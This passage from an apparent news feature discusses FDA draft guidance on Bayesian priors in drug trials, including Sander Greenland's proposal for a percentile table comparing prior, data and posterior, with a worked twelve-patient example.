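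Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek add that the FDA already uses prior information informally. They cite a survey of 912 applications, which found that the agency did not consistently cite earlier reasoning and that some approvals after a further review were based on a new interpretation of the same evidence. Writing the prior down would at least let others see such judgements.

### Greenland's table

Greenland, who once taught a workshop on Bayesian methods at the FDA, is less confident. He told Undark that "weakly informative" has no standard definition, and that he has reviewed studies in which a prior with this label weighted the results heavily towards a particular outcome. In a public comment on the draft, he asked the FDA to require a table showing percentiles of the prior, the data alone and the posterior side by side. The table below is a short version for the twelve patients and the optimistic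 prior. It uses the likelihood, rescaled to an area of 1, to represent the data alone.

| Percentile of θ | Prior | Data alone | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5th | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 97.5th | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The prior's range is narrower than the range from the data, so the prior contributes more than the twelve patients do, whatever the sponsor calls it. The prior's lower limit is also above 0.5, so the prior strongly favoured the new treatment before anyone had tried it. Greenland's full version has nine percentiles, from the 1st to the 99th. It would take a sponsor almost no work to produce and is easier to read than an effective sample size, so the FDA has little reason not to require it.

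The table shows how much a prior affects the result, but not whether the evidence behind it is strong enough to justify that influence. The FDA told Undark that its review is the main safeguard. Greenland doubts that this will be enough, because the agency has made exceptions to its guidelines before. The oncologist Pavlos Msaouel, who has run trials with drug-company funding, expects reviewers to notice attempts to game the system. Scott acknowledges that two scientists in the same field may reasonably disagree about how to use prior information, and that FDA divisions may answer similar questions differently.
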